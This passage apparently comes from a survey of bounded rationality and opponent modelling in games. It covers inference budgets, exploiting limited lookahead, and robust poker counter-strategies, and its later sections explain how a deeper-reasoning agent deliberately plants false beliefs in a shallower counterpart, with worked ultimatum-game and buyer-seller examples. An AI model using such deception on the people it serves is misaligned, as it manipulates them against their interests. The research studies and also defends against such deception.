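An observer can also mistake a limited search for a preference. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. An observer who saw only the second trip would conclude that the agent prefers blue. Quantal response can't explain the switch,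 because it assumes that mistakes depend on how much each option is worth and ignores how hard that is to work out.

The latent inference budget model treats the amount of computation an agent spends as a hidden variable, β. In a maze, β might be the number of steps the agent searches ahead. The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s is then

P(a | s) = Σ_β p(β | η) × π(a | s; R, β)

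Here p(β | η) is the probability that the agent uses budget β, and η describes how its budgets are distributed. The second term is the probability that an agent who values outcomes according to R chooses action a after a search with budget β. Jacob and colleagues look for the R and η that make all the observed actions most probable, so they jointly estimate what the agents value and how much they compute.

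Suppose an agent searches one step ahead 70% of the time and five steps ahead 30% of the time. It makes a move that a one-step search picks 10% of the time and a five-step search picks 60% of the time. The move's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the chance that a five-step search produced it is 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

Summing over many possible budgets takes little extra computation if the search can stop at any point and still give an answer. A 20-step search passes through all the shorter searches on the way, so a single run supplies every term in the sum.

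Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on simulated agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The model inferred these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for quantal response. The remaining errors seemed to come from misjudging how much the agents valued each exit. In the trust game, however, preferences were easy to infer, while planning horizons were hard to infer.

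For chess, the budget was the number of positions a player's search examines. When Jacob and colleagues fitted separate budgets for players of different strength, the model predicted 44.17% of human moves, compared with 43.64% when everybody had the same budget and 42.06% with no search. The closest alternative, which varied how much players relied on their first instinct, predicted 43.77%, or about 48 fewer of the 12,040 moves. The fitted budgets are more persuasive than this advantage because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which the fitting did not require.

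Both players in a chess game want to win, so this test didn't require the model to separate limited search from different aims. The budget also only roughly measures how far ahead a player looks, since a player can spend 100 positions on a few long lines of play or on many short ones. In a game where a speaker describes a colour for a listener to pick out, Jacob and colleagues instead let the budget count the rounds of reasoning about each other. The weakest pairs looked like purely literal speakers, and the stronger ones like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered how the listener would interpret them.

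Later work on chess uses thinking time as a second source of evidence. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict how long a person would think about each position, and made its search proportional to that time. Over 7,483 online games, its playing strength differed from its human opponents' by 49 rating points on average, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared models of human play with and without clock data. When players were critically short of time, the model without clock data played too well by about 15 hundredths of a pawn per move, while the model with it was off by 1.4 hundredths. A blunder by someone with a few seconds left is therefore poor evidence of how far that person would look ahead with more time.

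Limited memory can also distort the estimate. A player who forgets what it has worked out may abandon a long plan and look short-sighted. *More Than Irrational* (2025) points out that research of this kind had paid little attention to memory, and proposes a model of agents with limited memory.

An observer can sometimes read a language model's reasoning, but the text can overstate how far ahead the model plans. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, playing a board game won by the first player to get four pieces in a row. They extracted every line of play that the models wrote down before moving. The longest line averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people.

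The models also made little use of the later moves they had written down. A formula that scored only the position after the model's own next move predicted its choices better than one that used the whole written search. When the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times. Deleting parts of the written reasoning also showed that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow parts. The result may not hold for the strongest current models, which are well ahead of these and whose developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

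### Asking for plans and beliefs

Gill and Rosokha asked their students directly for their own plans and their beliefs about other people's plans, rather than inferring plans from moves. They paid the students for accurate beliefs.

The plans alone would not have been enough to identify a student's level. One student chose "always defect" and expected everyone else to do the same, which fits level 2. A level-1 player, who thinks the others choose at random, could pick the same plan. Another student also chose "always defect" but expected half the others to do so and the other half to answer each defection with two of their own, a belief that fits neither level.

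Gill and Rosokha classified the students using the error tolerance at which the most students fitted exactly one level. This tolerance let both plans and beliefs fall about 11% or 12% short of the ideal payoff. When they assigned students who fitted both levels to the one that matched the students' beliefs more closely, they also found a shift from level 1 to level 2 over the 25 games. The share of students at level 1 fell from 41.6% to 28.9%, and the share at level 2 rose from 27.7% to 37.1%. Around a third of students fitted neither level at both the start and the end.

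Among the students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a visual-pattern test of cognitive ability were about 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were 22 points more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first. Both effects remained when Gill and Rosokha changed the tolerance or the method of classification, but the effect of cognitive ability ranged from about 4.5 to 14 points.

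The same level of reasoning produced very different behaviour when the payoffs changed. Gill and Rosokha paid some groups 32 for mutual cooperation and others 48. In the first game, 84% of the level-2 students in the groups with the lower payoff chose "always defect". In the groups with the higher payoff, no level-2 student chose a plan that began with a defection. An observer might have called the first group selfish and the second group kind, but in the model, both groups' choices follow from what the students expected others to do. A questionnaire measure of kindness didn't predict a student's level, but Gill and Rosokha didn't build concern for others into the model and left that to future work.

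An opponent in a negotiation has no reason to report its beliefs honestly, so an agent usually has to infer the opponent's plan from what it does. This can work well when the agent knows how its opponent operates. In *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020) used the moves and messages of an algorithm called S# to model how it played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They predicted about 89% of its actions, and about 88% of the time they could tell whether it was trying to lead its partner or follow. But they built their model from the algorithm's design, which an agent facing an unfamiliar counterpart would not have.

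## Exploiting short foresight and the risk of misjudging it

An agent that knows how far ahead its counterpart looks can arrange for the damage to come one move later. Consider a game in which the players alternate and every point one of them wins comes from the other:

1. The agent either plays quietly, which ends the game level, or offers a bait.
2. The counterpart either declines, which ends the game with the counterpart 1 point ahead, or grabs the bait.
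3. The agent either lets the bait go, which ends the game with the counterpart 3 ahead, or springs a trap, which leaves the counterpart 2 ahead for the moment.
4. The trapped counterpart chooses between ending the game 2 points behind and ending it 4 points behind.

Suppose the counterpart looks two moves ahead and judges unfinished positions by the current score. At step 2, it calculates that taking the bait will leave it at least 2 ahead after the agent's reply, while declining will leave it only 1 ahead. It takes the bait and finishes 2 behind. A counterpart that looked three moves ahead would decline, and against that counterpart the agent does best to play quietly and settle for a draw.

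The counterpart would take the bait even if the agent announced the trap beforehand, because the score just after the trap still looks good.

### Committing to a strategy

Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, study this kind of exploitation in games with hidden information, such as poker. Their short-sighted player has a numerical estimate of how good each position is. The player looks k moves ahead and picks the action with the best expected estimate at that depth. At its next turn it looks k moves ahead again, and may drop its earlier plan because it can now see further. Within its horizon it predicts the agent's moves correctly.

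The agent must choose a strategy in advance, knowing how the counterpart will respond. A player's commitment value, or Stackelberg value, is the most it can earn by fixing its strategy first against a counterpart that best-responds. Kroer and Sandholm study commitment rather than equilibrium because finding an equilibrium strategy requires reasoning about the whole game, which a short-sighted player by definition can't do. Commitment also suits some practical cases, such as ticket inspection, where a transit operator settles on a pattern and fare dodgers respond to it.

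Competition between two firms illustrates the value of commitment outside zero-sum games. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If each firm best-responds to the other's current output, both settle on 4 units and earn 16. If one firm anticipates the other's response, it produces 6 units and earns 18, while the other cuts back to 3 units and earns 9. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, show that such leader-follower outcomes can arise simply because one firm has more computing power than the other. They also find that total output is 12.5% higher when both firms look two moves ahead than when neither does. In this example, each firm would then earn 13.5, less than the 16 it earns when neither looks ahead.

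### How hard the calculation is

The agent's best commitment is easy to compute if the counterpart looks one move ahead, has no information hidden from it, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or against the agent. The actions this counterpart likes best don't depend on the agent's strategy, so the agent can list them in advance. If a fixed rule settles ties, the agent computes a best response. If ties go against the agent, it solves a zero-sum game in which the counterpart may use only the listed actions.

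If the counterpart looks two moves ahead or faces hidden information, its preferences depend on what the agent plans to do. The agent then has to work out both which responses to induce and how to profit from them. Kroer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The problem is also hard when a one-move counterpart breaks ties in the agent's favour, even though the agent can't earn less against such a counterpart than against one that breaks ties the other way. The agent now has to find the best combination of its own choices and the counterpart's, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Unless every NP problem has an efficient solution, no efficient method can guarantee the agent more than seven eighths of the best possible payoff.

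Kroer and Sandholm's general method solved a poker game with 55 positions in under 0.2 seconds and most versions of another with 199 positions in under 2 seconds. It failed to solve Leduc hold'em, a small research version of poker with 1,935 positions, within two hours.

### When good estimates protect the short-sighted player

In the bait game, the counterpart's two-move lookahead would have been enough to protect it if it had known that the position after the trap was worth −2. In a game with no hidden information, a player with perfect estimates of each position's value is safe even if it looks only one move ahead.

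Hidden information removes this protection, as Kuhn poker shows. Each player puts 1 chip in the pot and receives one card from a three-card deck of king, queen and jack. Suppose the agent acts first and can check or bet 1 more chip. If it checks, the counterpart can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins. If the counterpart bets, the agent calls or folds. In equilibrium the agent loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. In one equilibrium it always checks at first, and calls a bet a third of the time when it holds the queen. A counterpart with the jack then does equally well by bluffing or checking.

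Now suppose the counterpart knows the equilibrium value of every position but looks only one move ahead. Its search stops before the agent decides whether to call, so it values a bluff as if the agent called with the queen a third of the time. The agent can commit to always calling with the queen. It also occasionally bets with the king, which makes a check slightly less likely to mean a king, so bluffing looks slightly better to the counterpart than checking. The counterpart now bluffs whenever it holds the jack and the agent checks, and it loses 2 chips each time. The agent wins about 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

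A counterpart that looked two moves ahead would foresee the call. Kroer and Sandholm's computations for Kuhn poker are consistent with this. With perfect estimates, the player in second position was exploitable when it looked one move ahead but secured the value of the game when it looked two. Perfect estimates often protected short-sighted players in this way, but Kroer and Sandholm prove that they don't do so in every game.

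In Kuhn poker, the agent's winnings rose steadily as Kroer and Sandholm added random errors to the counterpart's estimates. In the larger game, a one-move player did much worse than a two-move player when the errors were small. When the errors were large and independent of one another, both did about equally badly, since looking further ahead helps a player little if it misjudges the positions it sees. These gains are conservative estimates, because Kroer and Sandholm assumed that ties always went against the agent.

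### What a wrong model costs

These calculations assume that the agent knows how the counterpart estimates positions. Kroer and Sandholm warn that an agent that guesses wrongly can be exploited itself. In the bait game, the agent gains 2 by offering the bait if the counterpart looks two moves ahead, but loses 1 if the counterpart looks further. The agent should therefore offer the bait only if it thinks the chance that the counterpart looks just two moves ahead is above one third.

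The same trade-off exists for a model of any weakness in a counterpart, not just short foresight. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time, always playing paper gains 0.25 a round on average but risks losing 1. A cautious agent could play paper with probability p and the equilibrium mix otherwise. That gains 0.25p and risks p, so halving the risk also halves the gain.

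The agent can improve this trade-off between gain and risk by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It then gains 0.167 a round and risks losing only 0.333, because rock beats the scissors that would beat paper.

| Agent's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper a third of the time, equilibrium mix otherwise | 0.083 | 0.333 |
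| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced restricted Nash responses, a general way to find such strategies. Suppose the agent has a model of an old poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The agent can set up a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p = 0.75 and can otherwise play anything, including whatever hurts the agent most. It then finds an equilibrium of this game and plays its own side of it.

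In the rock-paper-scissors example, if p is below 2/3, the free part of the opponent's play can cancel the extra rock, so the agent plays the equilibrium mix and gains nothing. If p is between 2/3 and 8/9, the agent plays the mix of paper and rock. Above 8/9, it always plays paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above 0, no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss gains more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. The restricted response is the best reply to a blend of the model and the opponent that hurts the response most. A strategy with no larger worst-case loss would do at least as well against that opponent. If it also did better against the model, it would do better against the blend, which is impossible.

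They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. One opponent, A60, was a failed attempt at an exploiting program and was very weak. The strategy built to exploit A60 as much as possible won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the seven other programs. A restricted response won 582 from A60 and never lost more than 45 to any of the others. A near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60.

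The restricted response averaged 78 across all eight programs, against 56 for the near-equilibrium program, but this advantage came entirely from A60. Against the other seven, the restricted response averaged about 7 and the near-equilibrium program 51. Even a robust response does worse when the agent has prepared for the wrong opponent. The models also needed a lot of data, and Johanson and colleagues usually watched each program play 5 million hands, although 1 million gave reasonable results.

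### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some risk from the first hand. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) found a way for an agent in a repeated zero-sum game to exploit an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game over the whole match. The agent tracks how much it has gained from those mistakes and never risks more than that.

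Under this rule, an agent playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors can never start exploiting its opponent, because the equilibrium mix earns nothing extra from an opponent who favours rock. A lucky win doesn't count, since it doesn't come from a mistake that the agent's strategy profits from on average. If the game had a fourth move that lost 1 point to each of the others, an opponent who played it would give the agent a point. The agent could then risk that point by playing paper for certain in one round, even if the opponent answered with scissors.

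An agent willing to lose a small fixed total can exploit the bias without waiting for such a gift. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) connects this idea to the theory of learning from repeated play. It examines when a learner can cap its total loss relative to a safe strategy, however long the match lasts, and still come to earn nearly as much per round as the best single action. A learner can do both if it sees what every action would have earned. If it sees only the result of its own action, an earlier proof shows that it can't do both when the safe strategy is a single action, but the paper shows that it can under a mild condition on the safe strategy.

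Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used a related idea within a single hand. Kroer and Sandholm explain that it sometimes calculated a minimum for how much the opponent had lost through earlier mistakes. It could safely give that amount back, which let it choose from more strategies for the rest of the hand.

In games as large as full poker, agents can compute only approximate equilibria, so even their cautious strategies can earn less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation for Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) therefore measures safety relative to the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing strategy. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also argue that the traditional standard is too strict for agents that are already exploitable.

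### Exploiting with a limited search

Computing a restricted response normally requires solving the whole game, so in a large game the exploiter has to limit its own search too. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines restricted responses with limited search. At each decision, the agent solves only the next part of the game, with the opponent following the model with probability p and playing freely otherwise. Beyond that part, it uses estimates that assume both sides play an equilibrium.

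Apart from errors in those estimates and in the calculation, the agent earns at least the value of the game if the model is right. Its worst-case loss is at most

gain against the model × p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the agent risks no more than it stands to gain, and at p = 0.9 it may risk nine times its potential gain. In practice, the worst-case loss is well below this limit. In Leduc hold'em with p = 0.5, it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But to keep the guarantee, the agent has to keep including the parts of the game it has already solved, because the usual shortcuts give wrong estimates of how much it could lose. This makes the method too slow for long games such as Stratego.

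With p = 1, the agent relies completely on the model and has no protection if the model is wrong. This version won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind per hand from SlumBot, a public poker program, compared with 1,388 and 1,259 for two earlier methods. Milec and colleagues used SlumBot's actual strategy, so the result shows how much an agent could win with a perfect model.

Assuming perfect play beyond the search limit also makes an agent miss mistakes the opponent makes later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one ship in one square. The opponent always fires at the top-left corner last, so an agent that hides its ship there always wins. When the older method searched only one or two of the opponent's moves ahead, it assumed sensible shooting after that and scored 0.25,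 only the value of the game. When it searched three moves ahead, it won every time.

The 2025 method also lets the agent use the opponent model beyond the search limit, and it beat the older method at every depth. Against four predictable opponents in Leduc hold'em, it earned 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5 chips per hand, compared with 1, 5, 1 and 3 for the older method. Against 1,000 random opponents, the difference was small, 2.54 versus 2.48. The largest gains came against opponents who made their mistakes late in the game. An exploiter that searches only a few moves ahead can therefore miss chances to profit from another player's mistakes, much as the counterpart in the bait game missed the trap.

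### Checking a strategy before playing it

These methods all start from a finished model, but an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has to build one as it plays. The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, and treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. It then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence and computes a restricted response. Before playing it, the agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a preset limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss per hand over the limit.

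Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 24 flawed opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of 800 hands, the agent was gaining 0.209 chips per hand, about six times as much as a method that waited for proof of profit before switching to a full best response. An agent that played the best response to the same model half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it. The rock-paper-scissors example showed the same weakness of simple mixing on a smaller scale.

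Some opponents may fake a weakness to lure the agent into exploiting it. Li and Huang simulated an opponent that played badly at first, then switched to the best response once the agent began to exploit it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand on average, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25.

In exchange for this safety, the agent misses many opportunities. An agent with perfect knowledge of the 24 opponents would have gained 1.169 per hand, more than five times what this agent gained. Small weaknesses spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm. It takes about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, and 800 hands provided only tens of observations for each type of situation. Of the 12 opponents with such weaknesses, the agent began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.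 In a larger version of the game, three opponents made glaring mistakes worth at least 1.30 per hand to a perfect exploiter, but the mistakes came up so rarely that the agent gained nothing in 800 hands.

Evidence is even scarcer in poker, because players who fold don't show their cards. An agent may have to play differently to see more of them, and this can cost money. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this hidden behaviour an agent can observe without its expected payoff falling below a chosen floor.

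## Planting false beliefs in a shallower reasoner

The methods described so far exploit mistakes that a counterpart would make anyway, but an agent can also cause mistakes. If it knows how its counterpart learns from what it sees, it can choose a move that will lead the counterpart to a false belief, even if the move lowers its own payoff at first. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) show in *ℵ-IPOMDP* how this can happen when one agent mentalises more deeply than the other.

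### Beliefs about beliefs

Alon and colleagues use a framework called the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that has to plan without seeing everything that matters, so it keeps a list of possible situations with a probability for each. The interactive version adds the other agent to the list. Each entry includes a possible type of counterpart, meaning what it wants and what it believes. After every move, the agent updates the list by Bayes' rule:

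new belief in a type ∝ P(observed move | that type) × old belief in that type

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", because the agent then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

As in the trust game, a level −1 agent models nobody, and every other agent assumes that its counterpart is one level below it. A level-0 agent therefore only has to work out what its counterpart wants. A level-1 agent assumes that each of its moves changes its counterpart's beliefs, so it simulates the counterpart's belief update as part of its own. This lets it predict, before making a move, what the counterpart will conclude from it.

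This gives each move a later payoff as well as an immediate one. The later payoff depends on how far the move shifts the counterpart's beliefs, how much that shift changes the counterpart's behaviour, and how much the new behaviour is worth to the agent. The agent gains by making its intentions clear when both sides want the same thing, but it may gain more by misleading the counterpart when their interests conflict.

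A level-0 agent can't anticipate this. To represent a level-1 counterpart exactly, it would need a model that contained a complete copy of itself, which would contain the model again, and so on without end. If it added the two layers needed to model that counterpart, it would become a level-2 agent and be unable to model a level-3 counterpart exactly, for the same reason. The limit applies only to exact representation, since an agent can suspect a trick without being able to explain it.

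Alon and colleagues call a strategy deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much reward as any other and, for some period, leads the victim to consider a wrong type at least as likely as the true one. The false belief must also make the victim act against its own interest, and the deceiver must be the deeper reasoner. The last requirement makes the definition narrower than ordinary usage, because it excludes a poker player who bluffs an equally deep opponent. Since the framework assumes that deception requires greater depth, it can't be used to show that it does.

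### Posing as a random sender

The main demonstration is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver some of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as proposed. If not, both get nothing.

The receiver is at level 0 and can imagine only three kinds of sender, all at level −1. One picks uniformly at random from the 11 possible offers. The other two want to keep at least a threshold amount, 0.1 or 0.5. A threshold sender usually starts with a very low offer, goes higher after a rejection, and never goes higher after an acceptance. The receiver should keep rejecting a threshold sender's offers until the sender will go no higher or too few rounds remain to make another rejection worthwhile. It should accept every offer from a random sender, because rejecting one has no effect on the next.

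The real sender is at level 1 and has a threshold of its own. It does best if the receiver takes it for a random sender and stops bargaining. Suppose the receiver starts out thinking that the three types are equally likely, and the sender makes these offers:

| Offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from a threshold sender | Belief in a random sender afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accepted) | 9% | 1% | 80% |
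| 0.2 (rejected) | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0% | 100% |

The deception depends largely on the high opening offer. If the sender had opened with 0.1, the receiver's belief that the sender is random would have dropped to 7%. The second offer looks more like a threshold sender's, so the receiver rejects it to see if the next one is higher. The sender lowers its offer instead, which no threshold sender would do, and the receiver concludes that bargaining is pointless.

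From then on, the sender can offer 0.1 in every round. The probability that a random sender would make ten such offers in a row is about 1 in 26 billion, but any other sequence of ten offers is equally unlikely. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the receiver's list, so applying it doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly.

In the simulations, the sender also opened with a fairly high offer and then cut it sharply, and throughout the game the receiver considered a random sender the most likely type. The trick requires foresight as well as depth of reasoning, because a sender that considered only the current round would have no reason to open high. Alon and colleagues gave their sender a planning horizon that covered the whole game.

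### How much the deceiver gained

On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. These percentages are not shares of the surplus or gains over honest bargaining.

They come from a substitute for the measure that Alon and colleagues would ideally use. They define the victim's regret as the difference between what it earns and what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the trick, which is close to the test for exploitation used here. A victim can't calculate that, so they estimate it as

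actual reward − expected reward

A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver who accepts 0.1 from a sender it believes is random has an estimated regret of −0.4 for that round.

The estimate can exaggerate the harm. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing by offering more than half, and a deeper receiver would probably have to reject some offers to get even that. It could therefore hardly average 0.5 a round, the benchmark the estimate uses. The receiver still loses by giving up on bargaining, but the 70% figure doesn't measure that loss.

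### When the bluff meets a deeper opponent

A zero-sum game gives a cleaner measure, because whatever one side gains the other loses. In an earlier version of the paper, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, describe one in which chance selects one of two payoff tables for 12 rounds. The row player knows which table is in force. The column player doesn't, and neither side sees its payoffs until the end. The numbers show what the column player pays the row player:

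| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 row player assumes that the column player picks at random. In table 1, the top row averages 2 and the bottom row 2/3, so the row player picks top. In table 2, it picks bottom. A level-0 column player can therefore infer from the chosen row which table they are playing, and picks the column where it loses nothing.

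When table 1 is in force, a level-1 row player plays bottom. The column player wrongly concludes that it is table 2, picks left, and loses 4 points to the row player. On average, the row player finished each round about 7 points ahead, close to the maximum of 8.

A level-2 column player expects the bluff. It correctly infers from the choice of the bottom row that the game is table 1, and picks the right-hand column for a payoff of 2. The level-1 row player can't model an opponent who sees through the bluff, so it attributes the unexpected choices to noise and keeps losing.

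The deceiver can therefore misjudge its opponent, just like any other exploiter. Honest play earns the row player about 0 against either opponent, while the bluff earns 4 against level 0 and loses 2 against level 2. On average, the bluff does better than honest play only if the chance of facing the level 0 opponent is above one third.

### The buyer who feigns interest

The deceiver in the ultimatum game poses as an agent with no aims, but a buyer can also deceive a seller by pretending to want something else. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer who first walks to one of two items, an apple or an orange, and consumes it. The seller watches and sets prices for both items, and the buyer then has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two items add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Each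 step lowers the buyer's payoff by 1.

Under these rules, a naive buyer walks to an apple exactly when the apple's value to it is greater than the distance. If a buyer walks 8 steps to an apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to that buyer and charge just under that.

Now suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. If the buyer walks to the orange, it gains 0.5. The seller then charges about 9 for an orange, and the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If the buyer takes the apple, it loses 0.5. The seller infers only that the apple is probably worth more than 1 to the buyer, so it charges about 5 for each item. The buyer then gains 4.5 by buying an orange for 5, for a total of 4.

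A level-1 buyer finds this trick by planning around what the seller will infer from its choices. Alon and colleagues programmed it only to maximise its total reward, not to deceive. They measure how well it hides its preferences by the mutual information between those preferences and its first choice, which is how much an observer learns about the preferences from that choice on average. With the apple 1 step away, a naive buyer who made no mistakes would take it 90% of the time, and its choice would reveal about 0.47 bits on average. The level-1 buyer always takes the apple, so its choice reveals nothing about its preferences.

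A level-2 seller knows this and ignores the choice. That keeps it from drawing a false conclusion but doesn't reveal what the buyer is hiding. With no other information about what the buyer wants, the seller in the example still charges about 5.

### Where deeper reasoning stops paying

A level-3 buyer gains very little from its extra depth. It expects the seller's scepticism but can do almost nothing to get around it, so it mostly behaves like a level-1 buyer. Its few new tricks appear when the two items are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off in settings like this one.

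A seller can lose money by assuming that a buyer reasons more deeply than it does. When the apple is 7 steps away, a level-1 buyer takes it only if it is worth about 7.5 or more, because holding back earns a discount later. A level-2 seller who sees a buyer take the apple therefore charges about 7.5 for it. If the buyer is actually naive and values the apple at 7.2, it refuses that price and buys the orange for 2.5, though it would have paid up to 7.2 for the apple. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports the same problem in other simulations, where overly cautious agents mistook an honest partner for a trickster and did worse as a result.

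Researchers studying negotiation have also found that the gains from deeper reasoning stop early, but the step that matters most varies. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, simulated agents that negotiated without full information about each other. They call an agent that models nobody "zero-order", so their numbers are one higher than the levels used here. First-order agents gained little over zero-order ones. Second-order agents, which correspond to level 1, gained a great deal because they could reason about what the other side would learn from their offers. In the same group's earlier simulations of single-round negotiations, first-order reasoning helped considerably, and going beyond the second order didn't help further.

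The second-order agents had the same ability as the deceptive sender but used it to communicate their interests. Their higher scores aren't evidence of exploitation, since a deal that suits both sides better can raise both scores.

The value of deeper reasoning also depends on how much a shallow agent can learn from experience. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) used a game in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each square short of it, and earns 5 for each spare chip. Two players each make one offer to a third, who picks the better offer or refuses both.

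In one example, the first player is stuck at a score of −15 and the third at −5. The first offers to swap all their chips, which would raise the first player's score to 50 and the third's to 55. A rival's offer would raise the third player's score only to 50, so the third player accepts the swap. An agent that can predict its rival's offer knows what score its own offer must beat.

When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, agents gained little by modelling the others, because a zero-order agent could learn which offers succeeded. When these features changed, past results became a poor guide, and agents that reasoned about the others' goals scored higher. A deeper reasoner may therefore have only a small advantage in a routine negotiation that its counterpart has been through many times.

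Greater depth also requires more computation. According to Alon and colleagues, a level-k agent that considers M possible models of its counterpart has to solve M^k planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at level 1 and 27 at level 3, and each may be hard on its own. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* analyzes a different formal model and suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from tracking how a situation changes over time, rather than from nested beliefs, the usual explanation.

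### What the deception depends on

The ultimatum trick works because the receiver's list of possible senders includes a type it has no reason to bargain with. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that deception will occur whenever the deceiver would do better if the victim took it for another type. For example, if the receiver considered only threshold senders, a sender willing to go up to 0.9 could refuse to go above 0.5 and pass for the tougher type. That would still be profitable, but much less so than offering 0.1 for most of the game.

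A receiver could also protect itself by considering more types of sender, without reasoning any more deeply. Suppose it compares an ordinary random sender with a stingy one that picks only 0, 0.1 or 0.2 after the first round, and gives the stingy one a 1% chance. Each low offer is 3.7 times as likely from the stingy sender, so after four of them the receiver would raise that chance to about 65% and expect the offers to stay low.

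Even a receiver that recognises the pattern will go on accepting if it thinks the stingy sender also ignores rejections. To stop, it must either consider that refusing might change the offers or be prepared to refuse without knowing that. Alon and colleagues take the second approach, adding an alarm for behaviour that fits no known type and a policy of rejecting offers once the alarm goes off.

The deceiver has to know a lot about its victim. The simulated sender knew which types the receiver considered and how noisily it made its choices, and could reproduce how it updated its beliefs. If the receiver had refused low offers on principle, the sender would have given up part of its payoff in a generous opening offer and gained nothing in return. The receiver was certain that the sender was one of the three types on its list, and Alon and colleagues leave uncertainty about the list itself to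 future work.

Real victims may be easier to fool in one respect, because people are generally poor at detecting deception, as *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes. The paper also cites a theory that people assume by default that others are telling the truth. But people can abandon that assumption, so it is weaker than the simulated receiver's certainty, and a deceiver facing a stranger would have to guess what would make that person do so.

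## Exploiting the way a counterpart learns

An agent can plant a false belief only in a counterpart that forms beliefs about others, and many automated counterparts don't. A bidding program, for example, may keep a running total of what each possible bid would have earned and favour the bid with the highest total. Its depth of mentalising is −1 because it models nobody. An agent that knows how the program chooses its bids can still exploit it, because each of the agent's moves changes the totals predictably.

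### Regret

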